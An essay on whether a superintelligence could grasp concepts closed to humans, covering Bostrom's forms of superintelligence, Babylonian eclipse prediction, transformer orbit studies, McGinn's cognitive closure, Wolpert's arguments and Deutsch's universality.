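# Could a superintelligence reach a fundamentally new understanding of reality?

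## The question, its terms and the kinds of new understanding

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Writers on the subject mostly agree that such a mind would do intellectual work much faster than people do. They disagree about whether it would also understand things no human could, and whether that would be an understanding of the world as it really is.

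In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons would make possible, and whether humans could even imagine understanding it. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, and people have languages in which they can combine words into endlessly many new sentences. A cat has about 100 million neurons, by Wolfram's figure, and no such language. Wolfram compares humans to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". The larger brain could presumably simplify its thoughts for people, as if for a five-year-old, but it would use abstractions that they can't grasp.

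Wolfram also discussed the question in public with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. The California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which organised the event, listed further puzzles in its announcement, *Conscious AI Meetup w/ Stephen Wolfram*, including why elephants are not smarter than humans. An elephant's brain is much larger than a human's, so size alone cannot explain intelligence. Wolfram suggests measuring a brain relative to the size of the animal or the amount of sensory input it has to handle. For the question of superintelligence, the relevant measure is spare capacity for thought, regardless of the size of the brain or hardware.

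The comparison with animals shows one gap in understanding between smaller brains and larger ones, but it does not show whether a similar gap lies above humans. That depends on whether language, writing and mathematics have already carried people past the last threshold in understanding.

### Three forms of superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with people to making good judgements and doing original science. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can accomplish things that no individual can, but are not intellects and do much worse than one person at many tasks.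 For example, Bostrom points out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom distinguished three forms, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets them out.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. At a million times human speed it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and the outside world would seem to it almost motionless.
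- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best at tasks that split into parallel parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. It need not be faster or better at what humans already do. The model here is the difference between humans and other animals, or between people who have a certain mental capability and people who lack it.

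*Quality superintelligence*, the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, requires the quality form of superintelligence to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. That condition could matter because signals take time to cross a large mind, and a mind that grasped more than any human but thought more slowly would not qualify.

Only the quality form could clearly reach understanding that humans could not. A speed superintelligence might take a week to reach a theory that would have taken human physicists ten thousand years. That understanding would be new, but humans could have reached it with enough time. Something similar holds for a collective of human-like minds. *Superintelligence 5* argues that each form could eventually build the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". This seems right about tasks but less helpful about understanding, because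 a fast human-like mind that designs a qualitatively better one does not thereby understand what the better one understands.

Bostrom was unsure how firm the line is. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, he defended a difference in quality by arguing that a dog's brain, however much it was sped up, would not equal a human brain. But he added that if a superintelligence is computable, as he thought it would be, humans could in principle carry out its operations by hand, step by step, and so do everything it does. He still thought it might be least misleading to call a superintelligence qualitatively superior, because its advantage in processing power could be so large in practice.

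### Knowing, predicting and understanding

A person can know that something happened and predict when it will happen again without knowing why it happens. Some people in the past, for example, could predict eclipses but had no idea what caused them.

Babylonian astronomers of the last seven centuries BC wrote down the eclipses they observed. Each entry records a fact, such as that the Moon went dark on a particular night. They also had a cycle that historians call the Saros, which is 223 synodic months long (a synodic month runs from one new moon to the next). In *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*, Brack-Bernsen and Steele describe how the astronomers used this cycle to predict the dates and times of possible eclipses.

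A synodic month averages 29.5306 days, so the 223 months of a Saros take 6,585.32 days, or a little over 18 years. An eclipse also requires the Moon to be near a node, one of the two points where its tilted path crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Moon returns to the same node every 27.2122 days, and 242 of those returns take 6,585.36 days. The two totals differ by less than an hour, so after one Saros the Sun, Earth and Moon are in almost the same arrangement and a similar eclipse follows. The time beyond 6,585 whole days varies between about 6 and 9 hours, and Brack-Bernsen and Steele examine two functions in Babylonian sources that model this variation.

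The Babylonian predictions were good. *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* compares 40 predicted lunar eclipses with modern computation. More than half match real eclipses, visible somewhere on Earth, in which the Moon entered the Earth's full shadow. Most of the others match fainter eclipses, in which the Moon passed only through the outer part of the shadow.

But someone who has only the table cannot say why the number is 223, whether it would change if the Moon were farther away, or whether the cycle goes on for ever. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity answers all three questions. Every pair of bodies attracts with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Given the masses and distances, we can use this law to calculate the length of the month and the slow drift of the nodes, which comes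 from the Sun's pull on the Moon's tilted orbit. Those two quantities determine the Saros. They also show that any one series of eclipses must end, because the small mismatch between the two totals shifts each eclipse by about half a degree relative to the node, until the Moon misses the shadow. The same law also covers tides and comets, which an eclipse table does not. Understanding here means grasping why something is true, well enough to explain it and answer new questions about it.

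Explanation can also develop before accurate prediction. Science 2.0's *why greeks were theorists* relays the view of historians Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield that the Greeks cared intensely about theory but for a long time predicted the sky rather badly, while the Babylonians predicted it well but could not explain why their methods worked. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence of understanding, which can exist even when predictions are bad.

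The gap between the two has also appeared in machines. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in unseen solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational forces on the planets. This should have been easy if the network had picked up something like Newton's law while learning to predict orbits, since the forces follow directly from masses and distances, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would summarise them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, most of them odd, nested combinations of sines and cosines.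 The same search gave Newton's law every time for a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

This is not a limit on neural networks in general. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, made three changes to the design. They fed in positions as continuous numbers, where Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 unrelated bins. They added noise during training so that small errors would not compound. And they varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use many, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, which is roughly what Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century. When it could use only a few, it formed internal representations of force. This is because Newton's equations need only the present position and the one just before it, whereas fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the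 orbit. It would have been hard to tell from accurate forecasts alone which of the two accounts the network had learned.

### Five grades of novelty

A machine's "new understanding" could mean anything from a faster calculation to an idea that no human could ever have. The table separates five grades of new understanding and lists the observation that would place a case in each. External aids are writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people, when someone uses them to think what an unaided brain could not.

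| Grade | What is new | Observation that would place a case here |
|---|---|---|
| Faster use | Only the speed; the ideas are familiar | Experts with enough time reproduce the work by methods they already had |
| New result | A fact, proof or prediction in existing concepts | Experts can state it and check it in terms they already had |
| Learnable concept | A concept that no human had but that people can acquire | After instruction, people explain it and solve fresh problems with it on their own |
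| Aid-bound concept | A concept that people can use only through external aids | People succeed with the aid and fail without it, even after long training |
| Closed concept | A concept that no human could acquire | People fail with every aid and every method of teaching, while another mind goes on using the concept successfully |

Eclipses illustrate the upper rows. A computer that prints a thousand years of Saros dates in a second is an example of faster use. Edmond Halley got a new result from existing concepts when he used Newton's theory to map the path of the 1715 solar eclipse before it happened. Universal gravitation was itself a learnable concept. No Babylonian astronomer had it, but there is little reason to think one could not have learned it. Bostrom similarly argues that a gifted child from ancient Rome who grew up today could do what people today do. He doubts that any amount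 of education would let a modern human brought into an age of superintelligences become their equal.

Chess offers a case of a learnable concept that came from a machine. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without human examples. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from its internal workings and selected the new concepts by statistically comparing its games with human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied examples of these concepts, and all four did better afterwards than at baseline. Four players is a small group, but the result is a case of humans learning an idea that no human had taught them and then applying it themselves.

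Aid-bound concepts are harder to illustrate. Wolfram notes that people could not control quadcopters until digital flight controllers took over most of the work, though this is a limit on control and perhaps not on concepts. His other example, combinators, is closer to an aid-bound concept. Combinators are a notation, more than a century old, in which even addition becomes a pattern of abstract operators. Wolfram calls them almost impenetrable for most humans, though people can have a computer run them. But humans invented combinators, so at least a few people must have understood them reasonably well. The difference between learnable and aid-bound concepts is also a matter of degree, since hardly anyone does physics without paper. A fair test would let people use paper for the calculation and ask them to explain the idea without the machine.

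A closed concept corresponds to what the philosopher Colin McGinn called cognitive closure, the condition of a mind whose ways of forming concepts can never reach a certain property or theory. No human could state an example of a concept closed to humans. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider whether the internals of language models could contain such concepts. They distinguish systems that merely outperform humans, systems that produce ideas humans were unlikely to think of but can follow once they see them, and systems that represent and use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They support the third possibility by arguing that an idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so finite descriptions can pick out only some of them. The argument is sound, but it concerns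 only possible properties, and it would apply equally to any mind that communicates in finite strings. Pierucci and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether trained models use any of the properties that humans cannot describe.

### Why aid-bound and closed concepts look alike

If a machine makes correct predictions that no human can explain, and people do well when they consult it, that record fits an aid-bound concept and a closed one equally well.

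People may succeed with an aid without grasping the concept behind it. A scribe who copies dates from an eclipse table gets them right without understanding eclipses. By Bostrom's argument about simulation, people could in principle work through every step of a computable superintelligence and write down its correct answers, even those that rested on a concept they could not grasp. To show understanding, they would therefore have to do something with the concept that the aid had not already done for them, such as noticing where it should fail. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) raises the related worry that, in science, it is unclear what it means to understand a phenomenon through a tool that cannot itself understand.

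Failure to learn a concept is just as ambiguous. The concept may be closed to people, or the lessons may have been bad, the time too short, or the right aid not yet built. The grandmasters worked within a fixed time budget, and the researchers had already discarded any concept that they could not teach to another AI system. If one of the four grandmasters had learned nothing, the study could not have shown whether the concepts were closed or the examples were badly chosen. A closed concept is one that no teaching or aid will ever convey, so no finite number of failed lessons can establish that a concept is closed.

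The machine may also have no concept that humans are missing. If the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues had dealt with a force that physicists did not understand, its tangled formulas might have looked like an alien law of nature. The researchers could dismiss them because they knew the true law and because the formula changed from one sample to the next. Researchers in an unfamiliar field could still check for such changes, which makes consistency across new tasks one of the more useful tests. If the machine's apparent concept works everywhere, it probably reflects something real, though the test doesn't show whether humans could learn it.

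Looking inside the machine helps only partly. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers may find where an internal pattern occurs, switch it on and off, and measure the effect on behaviour without being able to say what the pattern represents. Some methods translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, then try to reconstruct the activity from the translation to measure how much was preserved. A large loss would suggest that ordinary language can't express some of the activity, but it could also mean that the translator was poor.

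Two papers from the summer of 2026 treat these lower rows of the table as a practical prospect. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) expects that humans may find it increasingly hard to evaluate, or even comprehend, theories that AI systems generate. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers discoveries that rest on new mathematics which AI systems could explain to one another but not to people. If AI systems did this successfully, it would be better evidence of new understanding than a single machine's performance, because it would suggest that the mathematics had definite content. Humans might still be unable to understand that content, or it might only have been badly explained to them.

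### Three claims that need separate support

The idea that a superintelligence would see reality in a fundamentally new way combines three claims.

1. Humans have fixed cognitive limits: there are truths that they could never understand, whatever time and external aids they had.
2. A larger mind would pass those limits.
3. Such a mind would know reality in itself, that is, the world as it is independently of how any mind perceives or describes it.

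The first can be true even if the second is false. Some limits may apply to every mind. Wolfram argues, for example, that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that in general no method finds their outcome faster than running their steps, and a brain of any size would face that obstacle. Human limits might also come from the kind of concepts that brains form, in which case a brain of the same kind with a thousand times the neurons would have the same limits.

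The second can be true even if the third is false, as the history of theories of gravity shows. Newton's theory went far beyond anything in the Babylonian tables. General relativity later replaced Newton's force with the curvature of spacetime, which hardly changed predicted eclipse times but gave a very different account of what exists. A superintelligence might go through many more such replacements, each beyond human understanding, and end up with a description that was better than all the earlier ones but still from its own point of view.

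The second claim depends on the first. If humans have no limits of the kind the first claim describes, a superintelligence cannot exceed them, though it could still be centuries ahead of humans at any given date. New results and learnable concepts support neither claim, because humans end up understanding them. Aid-bound concepts show only that unaided brains have a limit. Establishing the first claim would require a closed concept, and establishing the second would also require a larger mind that used it. The third claim needs a different sort of argument, because all these grades of novelty compare a mind with human minds rather than with the world.

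## Cognitive closure: whether some truths lie beyond human concepts

No human could state a concept that humans cannot form, so McGinn tried to show indirectly that one exists. He identified a property only by its role, as whatever about the brain makes it conscious, and argued that none of the ways people form concepts can produce a concept of it.

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, applies the term cognitive closure to types of mind. Armadillos, for example, are closed to elementary arithmetic, but humans are not. Closure doesn't make a property unreal or strange, since the invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible parts.

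A mind can notice a problem that it could never solve. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are always copies of perceptions, as the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas were. It could observe that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. The physical world would permanently baffle it, even though nothing in that world was inherently mysterious.

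Most of what science doesn't know is not closed in this sense. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) give three conditions for closure in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any other observer in the same place would have the same limit. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, not just for lack of time or money. Third, it must put the true theory completely out of reach.

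McGinn took the general idea from Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. Chomsky, a linguist, distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He reasons partly from language. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioğlu, 2016) quotes a passage in which he argues that the same properties of the mind that let people acquire human languages make other possible languages unlearnable. He thinks that people also have a science-forming faculty, which has limits for the same sort of reason.

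*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes the philosopher Fodor's view of epistemic boundedness, which is that every finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. Fodor dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as "just incoherent". If he is right, a superintelligence is bounded too, though perhaps with different limits from ours.

The possibility of cognitive closure is hard to deny. It requires only realism, the view that the world does not depend on what people can conceive, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel also defends. Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts this, but points out that realism does not establish whether any feature of the world is actually closed to us, or which one.

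### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn's argument for an actual case goes roughly as follows.

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he labels P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. People could form a concept of P only by studying consciousness through introspection, or by studying the brain through perception and inference.
3. Introspection does not reach P. It shows people what their pains and visual experiences are like, but not how these depend on the brain.
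4. Perception does not reach P. The senses present things laid out in space, and no spatial property of the brain would make it intelligible that the brain is conscious.
5. Inference from perception does not reach P. People form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. Physical data about the brain call only for more physical properties, and never for the one that explains consciousness.
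6. So humans are cognitively closed to P.

McGinn argues that P exists by comparing consciousness with life. Living things arose from inorganic matter, so there had to be a natural explanation of how they did, whether or not anybody could find it. McGinn thinks the same must hold for consciousness, which is a further biological development.

McGinn also argues that no human could understand a general theory of consciousness, even if someone worked out the human case. His reason is that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. A general theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and understanding that explanation would require grasping what the experience is like. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) replies that McGinn simply assumes people can't conceive of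 a bat's experience.

The claim about inference looks weaker than the claim about introspection. McGinn considers only physical data about the brain, but researchers also record people's brains while they report what they see, so the data already involve consciousness. McGinn could answer that this only correlates brain states with experiences and does not explain the link between them. That may be true of the results so far, but his conclusion covers every result that anyone could ever get.

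Dennett thinks McGinn hardly looked at the science. He counts seven uses of "seem" in two pages of the central argument, each introducing a claim that a cognitive scientist would challenge. McGinn had written that explaining consciousness would need an intermediate level of description, neither physical nor drawn from introspection, which human science probably could not create. Dennett replies that cognitive scientists were already developing such a level when they described the brain in terms of software.

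McGinn replies that computation does not explain consciousness either. Fodor partly agreed. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, he argued that computers had shown how a mere mechanism could be rational, but that nobody had yet had any good ideas about consciousness. He left open whether anyone would. The history of failure gives some reason for pessimism, but other problems also looked hopeless until somebody had a good idea.

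Demircioğlu's objection in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* is more damaging because it uses McGinn's own premises. If no spatial property could explain consciousness, and P does explain it, then P is not spatial. But the usual reason for calling Descartes's theory of the soul non-naturalistic is that it explains the mind by something outside space. McGinn can't easily reject Descartes's theory for that reason and still call P an ordinary natural property. He could say instead that P is spatial and people just can't see how it explains consciousness, but then he would lose his argument that people can't perceive P.

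### Wolpert's arguments from evolution

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022), the physicist David Wolpert argues for limits on human understanding without singling out any particular property. Brains, he notes, use more energy per unit of mass than any other organ except the heart and liver. Abstract intelligence has also been very rare in the history of life, which suggests to Wolpert that its disadvantages usually outweigh its benefits. Natural selection should therefore have left humans with about the minimum intelligence they needed to live as social omnivores on the African savanna. If fully understanding physical reality requires an ability that was useless there and did not arise as a by-product of a useful one, humans probably lack it.

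The same reasoning would have led us to predict, wrongly, that humans could not do modern physics. Boudry and colleagues illustrate this with a story about alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects at low speeds and in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved spacetime or quantum wave functions. The aliens are wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

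Wolpert sees the difficulty and asks why there is such a gap between avoiding lions and doing what Kurt Gödel or Albert Einstein did. He suggests that people's tools and culture extended their minds, which then produced better tools and culture. But he doubts that this loop has given humans any fundamentally new kind of ability. It may only have enlarged the ones they started with, in which case the distance from the savanna to modern physics could be tiny compared with what lies beyond. That is possible, but the energy that brains need is no longer much evidence for it. If an ability that evolved for one purpose can be extended as far as quantum theory, we can infer little about its limits from the conditions in which it evolved.

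### The statistical argument

Wolpert argues on statistical grounds that humans very probably lack the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. Every other species we can assess lacks them, since human science already contains things that no member of those species could understand. Humans are the one species we can't assess, so Wolpert extends the pattern to us using an argument along the lines of Laplace's law of succession, which he admits is crude.

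Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule works like this. Suppose that an unknown fraction *p* of all species is limited, and that before looking at any species we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance that *n* species in a row are all limited is *p*ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). The chance that *n* + 1 species in a row are limited is likewise 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next species is limited, given that the previous *n* all were:

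(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After one limited species, the probability that the next is also limited is 2/3, and after ten it is 11/12. Wolpert speaks of billions of species. After just one billion limited species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

The rule assumes that humans are another random draw from the same pool as other species, and there are good reasons to doubt that. If a billion species have had no science, the rule gives the next species about a one in a billion chance of having any, yet humans have it. Nor were humans chosen at random as the next species, since they can ask about the limits of their science only because they have one. Wolpert counts other species as limited because they can't follow human science, so his data consist entirely of species that fail a test humans pass.

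Species are also related. A thousand kinds of beetle inherited much the same nervous system from a common ancestor, so they are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

The answer depends almost entirely on which species belong in the sample:

| Sample | *n* | Probability that humans are limited |
|---|---|---|
| Every species, counted separately | 1,000,000,000 | 0.999999999 |
| Ten independent lineages (an illustrative number) | 10 | 0.917 |
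| Other species known to have science | 0 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 in the last row is just the assumption that went in at the start, because there are no data to change it.

Which row is right depends on whether science marks a difference in kind between humans and other animals. Boudry and colleagues compare other animals to adding machines, which have rigid limits, and humans to a universal computer, which can run any program given enough memory and time. Someone who had examined a thousand looms and adding machines would have predicted poorly what the first digital computer could do. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that human understanding is universal.

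A defender of Wolpert can reply that monkeys surpass rats and are still limited. If intelligence rises by degrees, humans belong in the sample with the other species, and the high figure is roughly right. But then the conclusion depends mainly on the belief that human intelligence differs only in degree, and the count of species adds very little support.

### Mathematics as strings of symbols

Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of human mathematics, in which every statement is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite set. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is a sequence of five symbols. A proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physicists write their theories in the same mathematics. Human language also has this form. Chomsky and Dennett, among others, marvel that people can build endlessly many sentences out of a few elements, but Wolpert is struck by how restricted human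 mathematics is, because people have never done it any other way.

Wolpert thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if language that developed for talking around a campfire could also express the whole of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might likewise find that scent trails covered everything it knew about. He also compares humans to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't answer our questions about physics and has no idea what a question is. There may be other mental tools, as basic to understanding reality as questions are, that humans have no idea of. Wolpert separates this worry from Gödel's theorems and from his own results about the limits of inference, since people can at least state those limits.

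Mathematicians already use finite strings to reason about infinite things, which is an obvious objection to Wolpert's argument. They have even developed infinitary logics, in which a single sentence can be infinitely long. Wolpert replies that they define and study these systems in ordinary finite sentences, which let us refer to the infinite structures but not grasp them directly. He also admits that his essay is a finite string of symbols, so his own argument may be incomplete if he is right. He doesn't see this as a reason to reject it, just as mathematicians keep their theorems even though they can't prove, within their own system, that the system is free of contradictions.

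The argument shows that the common form of all human mathematics is poor evidence that reality has that form, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that reality has some other form. It also poses a problem for anyone who expects a superintelligence to escape the limit, because a digital computer works on finite strings of symbols too. One of Wolpert's suggestions for getting past the limit is a machine that could do more than any ordinary computer, if anyone can build one.

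Even so, Wolpert thinks that humanity's successors, whether modified organisms or AI systems, will probably arrive within 50 to 100 years and be able to conceive of more than people can. He expects the big change to come from many AI systems interacting rather than from one very powerful system. He imagines them making smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that run automatically. Because such a contract can contain any program, humans have no general method for working out what a network of them will do. Wolpert compares the prospect with the flash crash of 2010, when simple trading programs sent the Dow Jones index down about 1,000 points in minutes, for reasons that he says nobody has fully explained.

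However, being unable to predict a network of programs is different from lacking a concept. The people who can't predict it know what a program and a contract are, and the AI systems would have no general method for predicting it either.

Wolpert presumes that humans will go extinct soon after their successors arrive, and proposes that one of humanity's last acts be to ask those successors whether there are things humans can't conceive of. A "yes" would be interesting testimony but hard to check, because the successors could not explain any of their examples to humans.

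### Picturing something and representing it

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn conflates two meanings of "understanding": having a true and coherent theory of a part of the world, and finding that a theory makes intuitive sense. People can have either without the other. Many once had a good intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which was false, and scientists might have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to them. According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn shows at most that a theory of consciousness would baffle people, not that they could never have one.

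A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, shows how people can represent things they can't picture. Each corner of a square needs two coordinates, each 0 or 1, so a square has 2² = 4 corners. A cube has 2³ = 8, and a tesseract has 2⁴ = 16. Four edges meet at each corner of the tesseract, and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. People can follow this calculation and extend it to five dimensions, but probably nobody can visualize a tesseract the way most people can visualize a cube.

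Boudry and colleagues use quantum mechanics as their main case. Physicists describe a particle's state with a list of complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible result of a measurement. The squared size of each amplitude gives the probability of its result. When a result can come about in two ways, physicists add the amplitudes for the two ways and then square the size of the sum.

A half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light into two paths, and a second half-silvered mirror brings them together again in front of two detectors. Each path contributes an amplitude of size 1/2 at each detector. With one path blocked, a photon reaches a given detector with probability (1/2)² = 1/4. With both paths open and suitably adjusted, the amplitudes at one detector add up to 1, so every photon arrives there. At the other detector they have opposite signs and add up to 0, so opening the second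 path stops photons from reaching it. Nobody would expect this from picturing photons as little balls that travel along one path or the other, but the arithmetic is easy and experiments agree with it.

Boudry and colleagues describe how physicists develop a feel for quantum mechanics, even though Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Beginners have to trust the calculation, but experts can often sense that a result is wrong before they find the mistake. Experts borrow intuitions from ordinary waves, and some learn alternative versions of the mathematics that suggest different comparisons. If understanding a subject means being able to explain things and answer new questions about them, physicists have a good deal of it. Their understanding is incomplete because they still don't agree on what a quantum state is.

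So bafflement is weak evidence of closure. But I don't think this disposes of McGinn's argument. In the 1989 paper, he considers the suggestion that people already have the explanation of consciousness but it feels wrong to them. He rejects it, saying that if God gave us P, the mystery would probably go away. He claims that people can't form the concept of P at all, which is a claim about representation. Answering it requires attacking his premises about perception and inference. Quantum mechanics helps there too, since amplitudes are not small versions of anything people observe. But physicists introduced amplitudes to explain physical data, and McGinn holds that physical data would never lead anyone to P. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

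### Bare brains and aided brains

Whether humans have reached a limit also depends on which external aids they may use. Dennett remarks that the brains people are born with probably can't grasp even long division without pencil and paper. Boudry and colleagues add that no scientist could model the Earth's climate unaided, and that scientists collectively understand discoveries, such as that of the Higgs boson, which no single scientist understands in every detail. People can combine these aids, and nobody knows which ones they will invent next. To establish closure, one would therefore have to show that no possible combination would help, which would take a great deal of knowledge about minds, future technology, and the supposedly unknowable thing itself.

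A defender of closure can accept the examples and reply that a human mind still has to interpret what the aids produce, using whatever concepts it can form. An X-ray film makes something invisible visible, and a computer carries out steps that people have specified. If humans can't form the missing concept, a faster computer will produce output that they can't interpret. Wolpert similarly worries that aids may enlarge human abilities without adding new kinds of ability. The history of physics counts against the strongest version of this argument, since people have used mathematics to form concepts very unlike anything they perceive. But it can't settle the matter, because any concept still closed to humans would not appear in that history.

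Boudry and colleagues also question whether human understanding would stop at a fixed point. Research might instead get slower and more expensive, like walking into a swamp, without ever reaching a point where the next step was impossible. That seems at least as plausible as a fixed limit. If so, a superintelligence would get much farther than people do, but there would be no particular truth that humans could never have reached.

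### Understanding a question but not its answer

Dennett has a different objection to the comparison with animals. A monkey doesn't understand what an electron is, but it isn't baffled, because it doesn't understand questions about electrons either. Humans do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. Dennett asks for a clear example of a creature that understands a question but is incapable of understanding the answer. He also argues, from Chomsky's and Fodor's own views about language, that if people can in principle understand all the infinitely many sentences of their language, they should be able to understand the ones that best explain consciousness.

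The philosopher Uriah Kriegel turned the point about questions into a logical argument, which *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) sets out in detail. Kriegel argues that a question is defined by its possible answers. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know the answer, but knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not. On this view, nobody can fully understand a problem without being able to conceive of a possible solution, so people who could not conceive of one to the problem of consciousness would not fully understand that problem.

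This works well for questions whose answers use the same concepts as the question, but less well for questions that ask why or how. A Babylonian astronomer could have asked why eclipses repeat, and known that a good answer would name a cause, without having the concept of universal gravitation. He could have learned it later, so this is not a case of closure, but it shows that someone can understand a question without having the concepts in its answer. McGinn disputes that people can always acquire those concepts.

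People could build infinitely many sentences from the concepts they have and still never express a concept they lack, just as the infinitely many even numbers include no odd ones. So the infinity of possible sentences doesn't settle whether some truths lie beyond human concepts either. Adding a new word helps only if people can learn what it means.

In his paper on the analogy with animals, Demircioğlu argues that some animal closure has nothing to do with language or questions. Even if an animal could represent questions, it still could not grasp some properties, and humans might be closed to some property in the same way. He also observes that understanding a question about a property takes very little, since someone who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" is already asking about space-time.

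If Dennett and Kriegel are right that people can understand the answer to any question they can understand, that would count against McGinn, whose example is a question people do ask. But it would leave open whether there are truths that answer no question humans could formulate, the possibility that worries Wolpert. Kriegel himself, in a remark Demircioğlu quotes, says we can't presume that a mind produced by evolution is immune to every form of principled ignorance.

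### Whether a larger mind would do any better

If McGinn is right about humans, a superintelligence might still be unable to understand consciousness. McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some possible minds could solve a problem that others can't, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. He thinks most closure is relative, but he is unsure about consciousness and writes that he would not be surprised if closure were absolute in that case.

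In a footnote, McGinn rejects the idea that more intelligence would help. He argues that however large our descendants' frontal lobes become, they will still fail as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language, so he suspects that whatever produces it is fairly simple, and the theory they are missing may be simple too. In his review, Fodor writes that people may be "smart in the wrong way", meaning that the problem is hard for them because of its type, not its size.

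A superintelligence with a million times human memory and speed might learn about brains from scanners and people's reports of their experiences. Its evidence would then come from perception and other minds' introspection, the two sources that McGinn thinks can never lead to P. If the machine were not conscious, it would be worse off than we are, because by the reasoning about bats it could not form the concept of any experience, and might not understand what there was to explain.

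A mind would need a different way of forming concepts to escape this limit. The only candidate McGinn can describe is a mind that thinks about brains and consciousness purely by reason, somewhat as people think about numbers. He suggests that we might imagine God's understanding this way. His argument does not require such a mind to be large.

Different kinds of minds may each be able to grasp things that the others cannot. Chomsky suggests that the faculties that make people good at some intellectual tasks may make them bad at others. If that holds for minds in general, a superintelligence with a different faculty might easily understand consciousness but be unable to grasp something every child knows.

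## Universality: whether human minds lack only memory and time

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people can explain anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a superintelligence could be faster than people or hold more in memory, but it could not have an explanation that people could never understand. This claim, known as universality, is that a mind able to follow any explicit procedure can, given enough memory and time, understand whatever any mind can understand. Part of the argument for it comes from the theory of computation.

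### Turing's universal machine

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a table of rules determines what it does next, given its state and the symbol it is reading. It can write a symbol, move one square left or right, change state, or stop.

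A machine that adds one to a number needs only two rules. Suppose the tape holds the number three, written as 111, and the head starts on the leftmost 1. If the head reads a 1, it moves right. If it reads a blank, it writes a 1 and the machine stops. The tape now holds 1111, or four. Multiplication needs more rules, but each one is just as simple.

Those machines do one job each. Turing showed that a single machine can do the job of any other. Someone writes the other machine's table on the tape in code, followed by its input, and the universal machine repeats four steps:

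1. It looks up the other machine's current state and the symbol that machine is reading.
2. It searches the coded table for the matching rule.
3. It makes the change that the rule requires to its copy of the other machine's tape.
4. It records the new state and position and starts again, unless the rule was to stop.

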